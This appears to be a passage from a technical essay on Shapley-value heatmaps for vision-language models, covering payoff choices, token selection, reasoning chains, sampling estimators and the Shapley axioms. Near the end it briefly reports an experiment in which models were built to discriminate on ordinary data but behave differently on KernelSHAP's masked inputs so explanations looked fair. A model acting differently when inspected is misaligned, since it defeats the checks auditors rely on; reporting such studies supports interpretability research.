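Patch A has its main effect when C is present, raising the likelihood from 0.10 to 0.90. Patch B has its largest relative effect in an empty image, raising the likelihood from 0.01 to 0.10. These increases are 0.80 and 0.09 in probability, but 2.20 and 2.30 in log-likelihood, because the first is ninefold and the second tenfold.

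Log values are easiest to read as factors. The values 0.81, 1.49 and 2.25 mean that the patches multiply the likelihood by about 2.3, 4.5 and 9.4. Before rounding, these factors multiply to 95, the ratio of 0.95 to 0.01.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the same unit to score the words of a prompt in text-only models. Their score for a prompt token is

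$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without token } \mu)}.$$

This leave-one-out score needs no mask. Its denominator includes every token in the vocabulary that could fill the missing place, each weighted by its probability in that context, which the language model itself supplies. The equivalent for an image would be to average over many plausible fillings of a patch. A VLM that generates only text cannot produce these fillings, so the analyst would need a separate image model.

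The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. It stretches the scale at both ends, so a step from 0.90 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.10. In the example, B still leads A, but only slightly, because the log-odds also give A substantial credit for its effect near the top of the scale.

The word "logit" is ambiguous here because machine-learning papers also use it for the raw score that a network gives each token before converting the scores to probabilities. If the raw scores of all tokens rise by the same amount, no probability changes, yet a game that uses one token's raw score as its payoff would credit the patches for the rise.

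Probability suits an analyst who wants to know how often a user would get this answer. The difference between 0.001 and 0.01 counts for little on this scale, since the answer is very unlikely either way, but the logarithm treats it as a tenfold gain in support. Such differences come mostly from nearly empty images, where the likelihood is low and the model's input least resembles a photograph. A log heatmap may therefore be more sensitive to how the model reacts to the mask itself.

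### Long answers

For answers of more than a few words, the logarithm has a practical advantage. It turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\log P(A \mid I_S, T) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(a_t \mid I_S, T, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Each token's log-probability can be treated as the payoff of a separate game. By additivity, a patch's value for the whole sentence is the sum of its values for the tokens, $\phi_i = \sum_t \phi_i^{(t)}$. The analyst can therefore split the sentence's heatmap into separate heatmaps for tokens such as "dog" and "sofa". This takes no extra runs of the model, because teacher forcing returns every token's probability at once. Heatmaps based on raw probabilities do not add up in this way, because the sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

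Raw probability also shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a likelihood of 0.59, one of 50 tokens has 0.005, and one of 1,000 tokens has about $10^{-46}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The patch values shrink too. A caption's heatmap may have tiny values only because the caption is long, so the analyst cannot compare their magnitudes with those for a one-word answer.

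Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. For a single answer, it divides every patch's value by the same number, so the ranking of patches doesn't change.

Some researchers exponentiate the average log-probability, which does change the ranking. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a length-normalised likelihood that *Tracing the Evidence* uses to test heatmaps, though not to compute them. If the answer in the three-patch example has four tokens, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the likelihood. The values become 0.130 for A, 0.194 for B and 0.347 for C, so B again ranks above A. A method that ranks patches by probability may therefore score lower in a test that uses the geometric mean, even if both are calculated correctly.

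The payoff can also be the sum of the token probabilities. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this sum in EAGLE, which searches for a small set of decisive regions instead of computing Shapley values. With a sum of probabilities, the maps for individual tokens also add up to the map for the whole text, and no single token can change the sum by more than 1. But the sum is not the probability of any text. If masking a patch lowers the probability of "frisbee" in a ten-word caption from 0.95 to 0.01 and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged, the likelihood of the caption falls by 99%, while a sum of about 9 falls by 0.94, or about 10%.

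The sum and the logarithm also weight words differently. Suppose the image raises the probability of a rare word from 0.0005 to 0.05 and that of a common word from 0.45 to 0.90. Under the sum, the image gets a credit of about 0.05 for the rare word and 0.45 for the common one. Under the logarithm, it gets about 4.6 and 0.7.

### Which words to score

Grammar determines much of a sentence, whatever the picture shows. When Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who made a painting, it answered that the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci. With the image blurred, it named Vincent Van Gogh. They then fed it the original answer with the blurred image. Words such as "painting", "was" and "by" had nearly the same probability as with the unblurred image, and so did the later pieces of Leonardo's name, because the first piece makes them predictable.

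Xing and colleagues therefore score only the words that depend on the image. For each token they calculate the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid I, T, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log P(a_t \mid \tilde{I}, T, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\tilde{I}$ is the blurred image. They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and add up their log-probabilities. They always leave out the answer's first token. Its probability often drops sharply without the image, which they explain by its influence on the structure of the rest of the sentence.

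Leaving the first token out of the score is risky for yes-or-no questions. In "Yes, the shark's dorsal fin is visible", the first token gives the answer. Teacher forcing supplies that "Yes" to the model before it scores the later words, so they are likely even if the fin is hidden. A heatmap without the first token would explain how the model completes a sentence that already begins with "Yes". For the answer "Frisbee", excluding the first token would leave at most the end of the word.

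In one of their measures, Chen and colleagues select tokens by a difference instead of a ratio. They score only "sensitive" tokens, whose value changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. They call this value a logit, but their formulas use probabilities. The two rules pick different tokens. A token that falls from 0.05 to 0.001 without the image loses 98% of its probability and has a log ratio of 3.9, but it changes by only 0.049 and is not sensitive. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.70 is sensitive, although its log ratio is 0.35.

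Both rules compare only the full image with no image, which Chen and colleagues consider a weakness. As they restore an image region by region, a token's probability can rise and then fall, ending near where it started even though the image affected it strongly along the way. In a Shapley game, such a token's patch values add up to nearly zero but can be large individually, some positive and some negative. Selecting tokens by endpoints would discard it. Chen and colleagues instead track a token's probability as they restore the regions in order of importance, and add up how far it is above its lowest value at each step. A token whose probability doesn't depend on the image scores near zero.

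Token selection matters less for Shapley values with a log-likelihood payoff than for Xing and colleagues' method, which optimises a mask directly. If a token's probability is the same for every coalition of patches, the dummy axiom gives every patch a value of zero for that token, so the token adds nothing to the sentence's map. If the payoff is raw probability, such a token multiplies all the values by the same constant. Selection is useful mainly because some tokens are almost constant. In a 40-word caption, the probabilities of 35 words may change slightly when patches are blacked out, and together these changes can add visible noise to the map. Drawing separate maps for the few words of interest solves this without a threshold.

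A model may divide its probability for a one-word answer among several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space. If a mask only shifts probability from one of these spellings to another, the likelihood of the original token falls although the answer is the same. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) deal with this in a text-only setting, where a language model classifies rows of a table, for example by whether a person earns more than $50,000. They take the ten most probable next tokens, add up the probabilities of those that match each class, and rescale the totals to sum to 1.

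Adding up the probabilities of different spellings clearly improves the payoff for a VLM's yes-or-no answers. Rescaling "Yes" and "No" to sum to 1 is more questionable. If most of the image is masked, "Yes" might have a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01, with the rest going to replies such as "I cannot tell". Rescaling raises "Yes" to 0.67, so the payoff no longer shows that the model has mostly stopped answering the question. That may be useful if the refusals are only a reaction to the mask, but it also hides any real loss of evidence.

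Chaudhary and colleagues then define the payoff on all the classes at once. It measures how close the class probabilities for a coalition, $P_S$, are to those for the full input:

$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}} \,\|\, P_S)}{\ln 2}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions with no overlap. This payoff credits a patch for restoring the model's original uncertainty. Suppose the full image gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.4, while one coalition gives "Yes" 0.99. The coalition scores higher than the full image if the payoff is the likelihood of "Yes". Under the JSD payoff, it scores about 0.79, below the full image's 1, because the model has become too certain. A positive value therefore no longer means that a patch supports an answer.

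Finally, the analyst can score an answer that the model didn't give. When a model wrongly answers "Yes" to a question about an object, Chen and colleagues compute the attribution for "No" to find the regions that would support the correct answer. In a Shapley game with probability as the payoff, the map for "No" adds little if "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers. A patch that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by about as much, so the map for "No" is roughly the map for "Yes" with the signs reversed.

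With logarithms, the maps differ. A patch that lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers its log by 0.10, but raises "No" from 0.01 to 0.10 and its log by 2.30. Subtracting one log map from the other gives, by additivity, the Shapley values for $\log\big(P(\text{Yes})/P(\text{No})\big)$. If black squares make both answers less likely by the same factor, that effect cancels. The same subtraction for "Frisbee" and "Tennis" shows which patches favour one sport over the other, and leaves out those that suggest a sport without favouring either.

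### Letting the model write a new answer

All the payoffs so far require token probabilities for a chosen text. Cafagna and colleagues and Goldshmidt avoid this by letting the model write a new response to each masked image. A separate embedding model then turns every response into a vector intended to capture its meaning. The payoff is the cosine similarity between the vector for the original response $R$ and the one for the new response $R_S$:

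$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(R), E(R_S)\big).$$

Identical responses have a similarity score of 1, so the patch values add up to 1 minus the similarity between the original response and the response to a fully masked image.

Cafagna and colleagues preferred this to token probabilities for two reasons. A caption's meaning depends on how its words combine, so explanations of single tokens may miss it. They also objected to the amount of computation, since each token would be a separate game with its own model runs. This second objection applies when the model writes step by step and the analyst explains each step separately, but not to a fixed answer under teacher forcing, where all the token games share the same runs.

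Similarity has a more lasting advantage for services that return only text. It is also less sensitive to rephrasing. Suppose the model gives "Frisbee" a likelihood of 0.90 on the intact image. On a masked image, it gives "Frisbee" 0.30 and "He is playing frisbee" 0.60. The likelihood payoff drops by two thirds, although a good embedding model would rate the two replies as nearly equivalent.

Similarity can miss a patch's effect when the wording stays the same. If a mask lowers the probability of "Frisbee" from 0.90 to 0.55, a model that always writes its most probable answer still writes "Frisbee", and the payoff stays at 1. The patch gets no credit in that coalition unless the answer changes, and then the payoff can drop suddenly. If the model samples its words, the response can change even when the image doesn't, so the analyst has to average over several responses to separate the patch's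 effect from chance.

The result also depends on the embedding model. Goldshmidt used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small for the GPT-4o experiments and notes that any suitable embedding model would do. But a suitable model has to distinguish answers that differ by a single word, which is demanding. "The man is playing frisbee" and "The man is playing tennis" share four of their five words, and an embedding model may rate them as close in meaning even though they are different answers to a question about the sport. Another embedding model might separate them more clearly, which would change the patch values even though the VLM's responses were the same. Repeating the calculation with a second embedding model takes little compute because the responses can be reused.

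### When the image acts through written reasoning

Many newer VLMs write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, which creates a problem for teacher forcing. Suppose the model writes, "The man is throwing a flat disc, so he must be playing frisbee. Final answer: Frisbee". If the analyst keeps all this text fixed and scores only the last word, that word stays very likely even with every patch masked, because the earlier text names the sport. The patch values then sum to almost zero, even though the image determined the answer through the reasoning.

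The simplest remedy is to score the entire response, including the reasoning, by its log-likelihood. The patches showing the disc then get credit for making the words "flat disc" likely, and patches showing other things the reasoning mentions get credit in the same way. If the model first describes the trees and the sky, their patches may get large values even though they had no bearing on its answer about the sport.

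VTRACE, the method that *Tracing the Evidence* introduced in September 2026, follows the influence through the text instead. It looks inside the network and gives every pair of tokens a score for how much the earlier one contributes to the later one. These scores form a matrix $\widehat{W}$. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and higher powers cover longer paths. VTRACE adds them all:

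$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I},$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can only influence later ones.

In one example, the decisive evidence is an officer's cap. By direct influence alone, the cap ranks 164th among 176 image patches. It ranks 51st if VTRACE follows the single strongest path, and 2nd if VTRACE adds up all paths, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge" in the reasoning.

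Shapley values come in only at the next step, which makes the scores of image tokens and prompt tokens comparable. The two players are the whole image and the whole text of the prompt. The payoff is the log-probability of the fixed response. Let $D_{\text{image}}$, $D_{\text{text}}$ and $D_{\text{both}}$ be the drops in this log-probability when padding replaces the image, the prompt text, or both. The image's Shapley value is

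$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D_{\text{image}} + (D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}})\big],$$

the average of the drop from removing the image first and the further drop from removing it after the text. The text's value follows by swapping the two labels. If the drops are 2, 3 and 4, the image gets 1.5 and the text 2.5, which add up to 4. The image's share is 37.5%, and VTRACE rescales all the image scores by one common factor so that they make up that share of the total. The order of the patches within the image stays the same.

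In this game, the prompt text is a player and receives credit, whereas in a game played by patches alone, everything the question contributes belongs to the baseline. The response's earlier words remain in place even when both players are absent, so neither player gets credit for what those words still contribute through grammar or previous reasoning.

The Shapley step makes a modest difference to the results. *Tracing the Evidence* tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B with six sets of visual reasoning questions, restoring image and prompt tokens in order of importance. Without the Shapley step, the average insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.602. Without the indirect paths, it fell to 0.470. VTRACE skips the rescaling if either player's value is zero or negative, which can happen when the image makes the response less likely.

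Both VTRACE and its tests keep the written reasoning frozen. They can show that the cap supports the words the model wrote, but they cannot show what it would have written with the cap hidden. It might have noticed the uniform and reached the same answer by another route. To measure the image's full effect on the final answer, the payoff would have to cover every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might write for a masked image:

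$$P(A \mid I_S, T) = \sum_r P(r \mid I_S, T)\, P(A \mid I_S, T, r).$$

No one can list all these chains, but the analyst can have the model write several for each coalition and count how many end in "Frisbee". Ten chains for each of 1,000 masked images would require 10,000 complete responses, compared with 1,000 teacher-forced runs for a fixed answer. Even then, if the true probability were 0.5, the share of ten chains ending in "Frisbee" would typically be off by about 0.16.

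## Estimating the values with a limited number of model runs

The VLM can run on only a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions of a 144-patch image. Zhu and colleagues run it on 1,000, or about seven per patch. An estimator is a rule for choosing which coalitions to run and turning their payoffs into 144 values. With so few runs, a poor estimator can produce a heatmap that looks convincing but is far from the true Shapley values.

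### Random orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging each patch's effect over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. In each order, the analyst starts from the fully masked image and uncovers one patch at a time. With 144 patches, the first order takes 145 runs. Each further order takes 143, because the fully masked and fully uncovered images are the same in every order. At that rate, 1,000 runs are enough for just under seven orders.

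The average is correct in the long run, but with only seven orders it is still noisy. In the earlier example, either of two patches, A and B, is enough for the answer. Patch A gets a credit of 0.8 in half the orders and zero in the other half, so its credits have a standard deviation of 0.4. Over seven orders, the standard error is 0.4/√7, or about 0.15, on a true value of 0.4. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 1,600 orders, or about 229,000 runs.

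Similar sampling has been practical for VLMs when there are fewer players. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* uses a Monte Carlo (random sampling) estimator from the SHAP library, with video frames and words as players. Its questions are multiple-choice, and each run returns the model's scores for all the options, so the same set of runs gives Shapley values for every option, including the wrong ones.

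### A small model that imitates the large one

Zhu and colleagues avoid most of the VLM runs by training a surrogate, a small network that imitates the VLM's payoff on masked versions of one image. The surrogate is a two-layer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, which they fit to the 1,000 masks and their likelihoods. Its input is the list of 144 zeros and ones that describes a mask, and its output is a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error,

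$$\frac{1}{1000} \sum_{m} \big( P_\theta(m) - P(A \mid I_m, T) \big)^2.$$

The perceptron's input specifies only which image patches are visible, not their pixels. It learns how the likelihood of one answer depends on the visible patches of one image, so a new image or question requires a new perceptron.

The Shapley values then come from the perceptron alone. For each patch $i$, Zhu and colleagues sample $Q$ coalitions without that patch and average the difference that adding it makes:

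$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \big[ P_\theta(S_q \cup \{i\}) - P_\theta(S_q) \big].$$

They do not give $Q$, but it can be large because a perceptron takes almost no time to run. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which applied an earlier version of this method to image classifiers, used 50,000 Monte Carlo samples. With that many samples per patch, a standard deviation of 0.4 would give a standard error of about 0.002. But the standard error measures only how closely the average matches the perceptron's Shapley values, so more samples will not help if the perceptron imitates the VLM badly.

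One explanation takes about 150 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 200 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter version, on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. Even if the VLM runs take up all 150 seconds, they average only 0.15 seconds each. At that rate, the 229,000 runs in the permutation example would take nine and a half hours, so the surrogate saves a lot of time. The method is still slow for large studies, since explaining 1,000 images would take about 42 hours. Zhu and colleagues list the running time as a limitation.

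Zhu and colleagues don't report how closely the perceptron matches the VLM on masks outside its training set. Even with seven hidden units, it has 1,023 adjustable parameters, so it can overfit 1,000 examples. They also don't test how the heatmaps change with more masks or a different grid. They average their results over three random seeds but don't show how much the heatmaps differ between seeds, which would give a rough idea of the noise.

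Sun and colleagues do more to make their surrogate accurate. It imitates ResNet-50 and reuses that classifier's final layer with its parameters frozen, so it only has to learn to reproduce the features that enter that layer. They argue that this makes the surrogate more accurate than a linear model such as LIME's, though they acknowledge that surrogates in general can reduce faithfulness. Zhu and colleagues' perceptron shares no layer with the VLM, which keeps the method independent of the VLM's architecture but means the perceptron has to learn everything from the 1,000 likelihoods.

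Both papers also make the same mistake in the printed Shapley formula. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the sum runs from $q = 1$ to $N$ and the divisor is $\binom{N-1}{q-1}$, but they define the inner coalitions as having size $q$ instead of $q - 1$. As printed, the formula leaves out the empty coalition and ends with a term for 144 visible patches chosen from only 143. The mistake doesn't affect the estimates if the code samples coalition sizes correctly, because the Monte Carlo average does not use the index.

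### The coalitions the surrogate never sees

Zhu and colleagues write only that they generate the masks "randomly". If that means a fair coin flip for each patch, the number of visible patches averages 72 with a standard deviation of 6. About 99.8% of the masks would have between 54 and 90 visible patches.

Because the Shapley value weights all 144 coalition sizes equally, the 37 sizes from 54 to 90 carry 37/144, or about 26%, of the weight. The remaining 74% would depend on the perceptron's predictions for images with far fewer or far more visible patches than almost any it was trained on. This calculation applies only if coin flips decide which patches are masked, and it does not measure the error in any published heatmap.

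In an extreme case, random masking can miss a region's effect entirely. Suppose a dog's face covers ten patches, and the model can answer "Dog" from any one of them. The likelihood of that answer is 0.9 unless all ten are masked, in which case it is 0.1. By symmetry, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.08. If a coin flip decides whether each patch is masked, all ten are masked in one image out of 1,024 on average, and there is a 38% chance that this never happens in 1,000 masks. The perceptron would then be trained only on likelihoods of 0.9 and would give the whole face a value of about zero.

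The analyst can avoid this by first picking a number from 0 to 144, each equally likely, and then showing that many patches, chosen at random. All ten face patches would then be masked in about 91 of the 1,000 images, or one in 11. In real images, the likelihood probably falls more gradually as parts of a face disappear, so coin flips would usually detect some effect. Zhu and colleagues' heatmaps tend to centre on the object, which would be unlikely if the perceptron had learned nothing.

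The same issue arises when the analyst samples coalitions for the perceptron. If every coalition is equally likely, the average converges to the Banzhaf value, another index from game theory, rather than the Shapley value, even if the perceptron makes no prediction errors.

The efficiency axiom allows a check that needs only two more VLM runs, one on the intact image and one on the fully masked image. These runs give $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, and the 144 estimated values should add up to this difference. In the dog example, the difference is 0.8 but the estimates would add up to about zero, which reveals the failure. A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual values are right, since errors in different patches can cancel. A better check would also compare the perceptron with the VLM on a few dozen new masks, including some that hide or show only a few patches.

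### KernelSHAP and the choice of coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a regression. It assumes for the moment that the patches simply add up, so that the payoff of a coalition is $v(\varnothing)$ plus the values of its visible patches. It then looks for the values that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} w(S) \Big[ v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}.$$

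The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions because their weights would be infinite. KernelSHAP instead requires the values to add up exactly to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$.

With these weights, solving the regression over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values, even if the payoff is not additive. In practice, the analyst can run the model on only a sample of coalitions and solve the smaller regression. Each run helps estimate every patch's value. If the payoff is additive, a little over 144 suitable runs are enough to get exact values.

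The weights are largest for coalitions with very few or nearly all patches visible. The 144 coalitions with one visible patch together have 36 times the total weight of all the coalitions with 72. If the analyst draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, about 9.5% will have between 54 and 90 visible patches, compared with 99.8% if a coin flip decides whether each patch is visible.

Cafagna and colleagues run the coalitions in order from the highest weight to the lowest, as far as the budget allows, instead of sampling them at random. Measured against exact values, the errors were orders of magnitude smaller than with random sampling. However, the budgets in that test were a half, a quarter and an eighth of all coalitions, which is possible only with few players. With 144 patches, 1,000 runs cover practically none of the coalitions.

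In their grid experiment, they explained the answer "drinking" with grids of 16, 64 and 256 patches, using 2,048 runs for each grid. They present the results as an example of how a limited budget leads to unreliable explanations. The payoff was the similarity between the original and new responses, not a likelihood. The evidence is also visual, since they give no exact values for these grids.

The larger grids would fail because of the order in which the program runs the coalitions. For 16 patches, 2,048 runs include every coalition with up to three patches visible or up to three masked, and some with four. For 64 patches, the same number of runs covers every coalition with one patch visible or masked, but less than half of those with two visible or masked. For 256 patches, it covers 2% of those with two. If the program goes through equally weighted pairs in reading order, nearly all the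 pairs it reaches will contain one of the first few patches in the top row.

Starting with coalitions that have almost no patches or almost all patches visible can miss effects that sampling by coin flips would detect. Suppose the answer needs any two of three patches. Showing only one patch or masking only one changes nothing, so these coalitions don't reveal which three patches matter, and the regression spreads the credit evenly over the whole image. The first coalitions that can reveal them have two patches visible or two masked. A 144-patch grid has 20,592 of those, and a budget of 1,000 runs would cover about 3% of them.

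### Correcting the surrogate with its own errors

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, keep the surrogate but correct its mistakes. Let $v$ be the true payoff and $f$ the surrogate's prediction. By additivity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f).$$

The first term is the surrogate's Shapley value. The second is the Shapley value of a game whose payoff is the surrogate's error, and the analyst can estimate it from coalitions already run through the real model. For example, if the surrogate predicts a likelihood 0.2 too low whenever the disc is visible, the second term adds 0.2 to the disc's value.

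The analyst has to measure the surrogate's errors on coalitions it was not trained on, or the correction will be biased. Witter and colleagues divide the runs into ten groups, train a surrogate on nine of them and measure its errors on the tenth. They repeat this for each group and average the results. The estimate is unbiased even when the surrogate is poor, though a poor surrogate makes it noisier. When the surrogate was a set of decision trees, reusing the training runs for the correction typically gave 1.8 times as much error as using held-out runs.

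They compared five estimators on eight tabular datasets, where they could compute the exact Shapley values. The budget was 40 model runs per player. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values.

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 14.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.8 |
| Linear surrogate, corrected | 5.4 |
| Leverage SHAP | 4.6 |
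| Decision-tree surrogate, corrected | 1.4 |

Leverage SHAP is KernelSHAP with a better rule for choosing the coalitions. The corrected linear surrogate uses the same regression, so the similar results are expected. All five errors are small, and even for permutation sampling, the square root of the mean error is about 4%.

The advantage of the decision trees may not carry over to a VLM. Witter and colleagues needed exact values for comparison, so on datasets with 30 or more inputs, the model they explained was itself a collection of decision trees. A surrogate made of trees is a natural match for such a model. The ranking also varied between datasets, and Leverage SHAP had the smallest error on the Real Estate data.

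The budgets differ even more. Forty runs per player would mean 5,760 runs for a 144-patch image, which would take over 14 minutes at 0.15 seconds each. Zhu and colleagues use seven runs per patch, fewer than the smallest budget in these experiments, which is ten per player. At low budgets the decision trees did worse than KernelSHAP, presumably because they had too little data to learn from. Witter and colleagues also describe Proxy SPEX, a different tree-based estimator that does better than KernelSHAP with up to five runs per player but worse at moderate and larger budgets. So it is unclear whether a flexible surrogate such as Zhu and colleagues' perceptron is more accurate than a plain linear regression on the same 1,000 runs.

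The correction could be added to Zhu and colleagues' method without any more VLM runs, provided the masks cover all coalition sizes. It weights each error by how rarely the sampling rule would produce that coalition. If coin flips decide which patches to mask, the sample will almost certainly contain no nearly intact images, so the correction will have no errors to weight for coalitions of that size.

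### Fewer players or a trained estimator

With fewer patches, the analyst can run every coalition and needs no estimator. An example in the documentation of shapiq, an open-source library for Shapley values, divides a vision transformer's input into a 3 × 3 grid and uses the probability of the top class as the payoff. Nine patches have only 512 coalitions. Running them all on LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same rate would take at most 77 seconds, about half the time Zhu and colleagues' estimate takes. The values would be exact, but each patch would be as large as 16 of theirs.

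*LCE* (2024), a method for explaining classifiers of ultrasound images, makes the same trade-off. It follows Sun and colleagues in using meaningful regions as players, but uses so few that it needs neither a surrogate nor Monte Carlo sampling. It omits the surrogate because, according to the paper, a surrogate makes explanations less faithful.

Hierarchical methods are meant to provide fine detail while keeping the game small. They generally compute values for a few large blocks and then subdivide only those that matter. Cafagna and colleagues mention h-SHAP as an example for images. Dividing an image into quarters gives 16 coalitions, which take 16 runs. Dividing the most important quarter into four takes another 16, so 32 runs are enough to narrow the evidence to a block the size of nine patches in Zhu and colleagues' grid. But a quarter that contains both supporting and opposing evidence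 may have a value near zero, and the method would never subdivide it. Evidence spread over several quarters also requires more subdivisions, so the method saves fewer runs.

Learned estimators shift computation from each individual explanation to a training phase. ViT Shapley, Covert and colleagues' network for vision transformers, learns from many images and masks, then takes a single pass per new image. It can train without exact Shapley values by minimising KernelSHAP's regression error. Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, make Shapley estimation an additional task in training the vision model itself, with minor changes to its structure. The model then divides its prediction score among the patches as part of its normal operation.

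Neither approach transfers easily to a deployed VLM. A classifier has a fixed list of categories, so a learned estimator can produce one heatmap for each. For a VLM, the estimator would also need the question and answer as inputs, and its training set would have to cover the variety of both. Fan and colleagues' approach also requires training the model being explained, which users with access only to its output probabilities cannot do.

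### How much evidence there is for generative models

The most careful tests of accuracy use games that are small or do not involve images. *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates Shapley values with a Gaussian process, a type of regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its image tests have 14 to 16 players. For a vision transformer with a 4 × 4 grid, the smallest error among the methods compared was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ with 4,096 runs and 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ with 8,192. With 8,192 runs, the largest error was about 60 times the smallest, so the choice of estimator mattered much more than doubling the number of runs.

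| Source | Model explained | Players | Model runs | Runs per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Generative VLMs | 144 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Cafagna and colleagues, largest grid | Generative VLM | 256 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Cafagna and colleagues, smallest grid | Generative VLM | 16 | 2,048 | 128 |
| Witter and colleagues | Models of tabular data | Varies | Varies | 40 |
| shapiq | Image classifier | 9 | 512 | 57 |
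| *ShapleyOG* | Image classifier | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |

Studies have so far explained generative VLMs with surrogates, KernelSHAP and Monte Carlo sampling. Goldshmidt also used sampling, with a few objects as the players. The corrected surrogates, ViT Shapley and the Gaussian process have been tested on tabular data or classifiers, not on generative VLMs. Among the patch and tabular games in the table, the fine grids on VLMs have the fewest runs per player, and their values have not been checked against exact ones.

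Zhu and colleagues' perceptron could be tested directly on a 3 × 4 grid, which has 12 patches and 4,096 coalitions. LLaVA-1.5-7B could run all of them in about ten minutes on their hardware, giving exact Shapley values. An analyst could then train the perceptron on 84 of these coalitions, again seven per patch, and compare its estimates with the exact values. Repeating this with coin-flip masks and with masks of evenly distributed sizes would show how much the sampling rule matters for a real VLM. The test would measure an error that is currently unknown, though it would not settle the accuracy of a 144-patch heatmap.

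## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

The axioms guarantee how a heatmap of exact Shapley values divides the image's effect among the patches, but the analyst still has to justify the choice of patches, mask and payoff. Even exact values don't show whether changing a bright patch would change the answer.

### The case for the Shapley value

Once the patches, the mask and the payoff are fixed, the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. A small example shows what is lost by giving up each property.

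An image has four patches, A, B, C and D. To keep the numbers simple, the likelihood of the model's answer is 1 if C and at least one of A and B are visible, and 0 otherwise. C might show the disc, while A and B each show part of the thrower. D is a piece of lawn with no effect. A, B and C can appear in six orders. C raises the likelihood from 0 to 1 in four of them, A in one and B in one, so their Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B.

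| Rule | Axiom it breaks | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares for all patches | Dummy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Credit from the single order C, A, B, D | Symmetry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares for patches that ever have an effect | Additivity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 5/4 |

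The Banzhaf value averages a patch's marginal contributions over all coalitions, with equal weight for each.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider additivity the weakest of the axioms. They argue that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, yet without additivity the Shapley value is no longer unique, which they illustrate with a rule like the one in the fourth row. The objection is weaker for VLMs with a log-likelihood payoff, because additivity lets an analyst split a caption's heatmap by word. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem uses consistency in place of additivity.

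The choice of rule matters only when the patches' effects depend on one another. If a patch adds the same amount to every coalition, its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and leave-one-out score all equal that amount. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the equivalent result for a linear model, where a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average.

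The four axioms refer only to the payoff, not to the network. Suppose a VLM's output doesn't depend directly on the thrower's arm, but the inpainting model that fills the hidden patches adds a disc whenever the arm is visible. The arm then gets a positive value. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the arm affects the payoff, but only through the inpainting model.

Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing values to replace hidden features. If these values depend on what is visible, the method can credit features the model ignores. Some researchers want this because it can reveal that one feature stands in for another. If the values don't depend on what is visible, the model has to process unnatural inputs, such as images with patches blacked out. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers exploited this second weakness by building models that discriminated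 on ordinary data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations looked fair.

### The same evidence in a different grid

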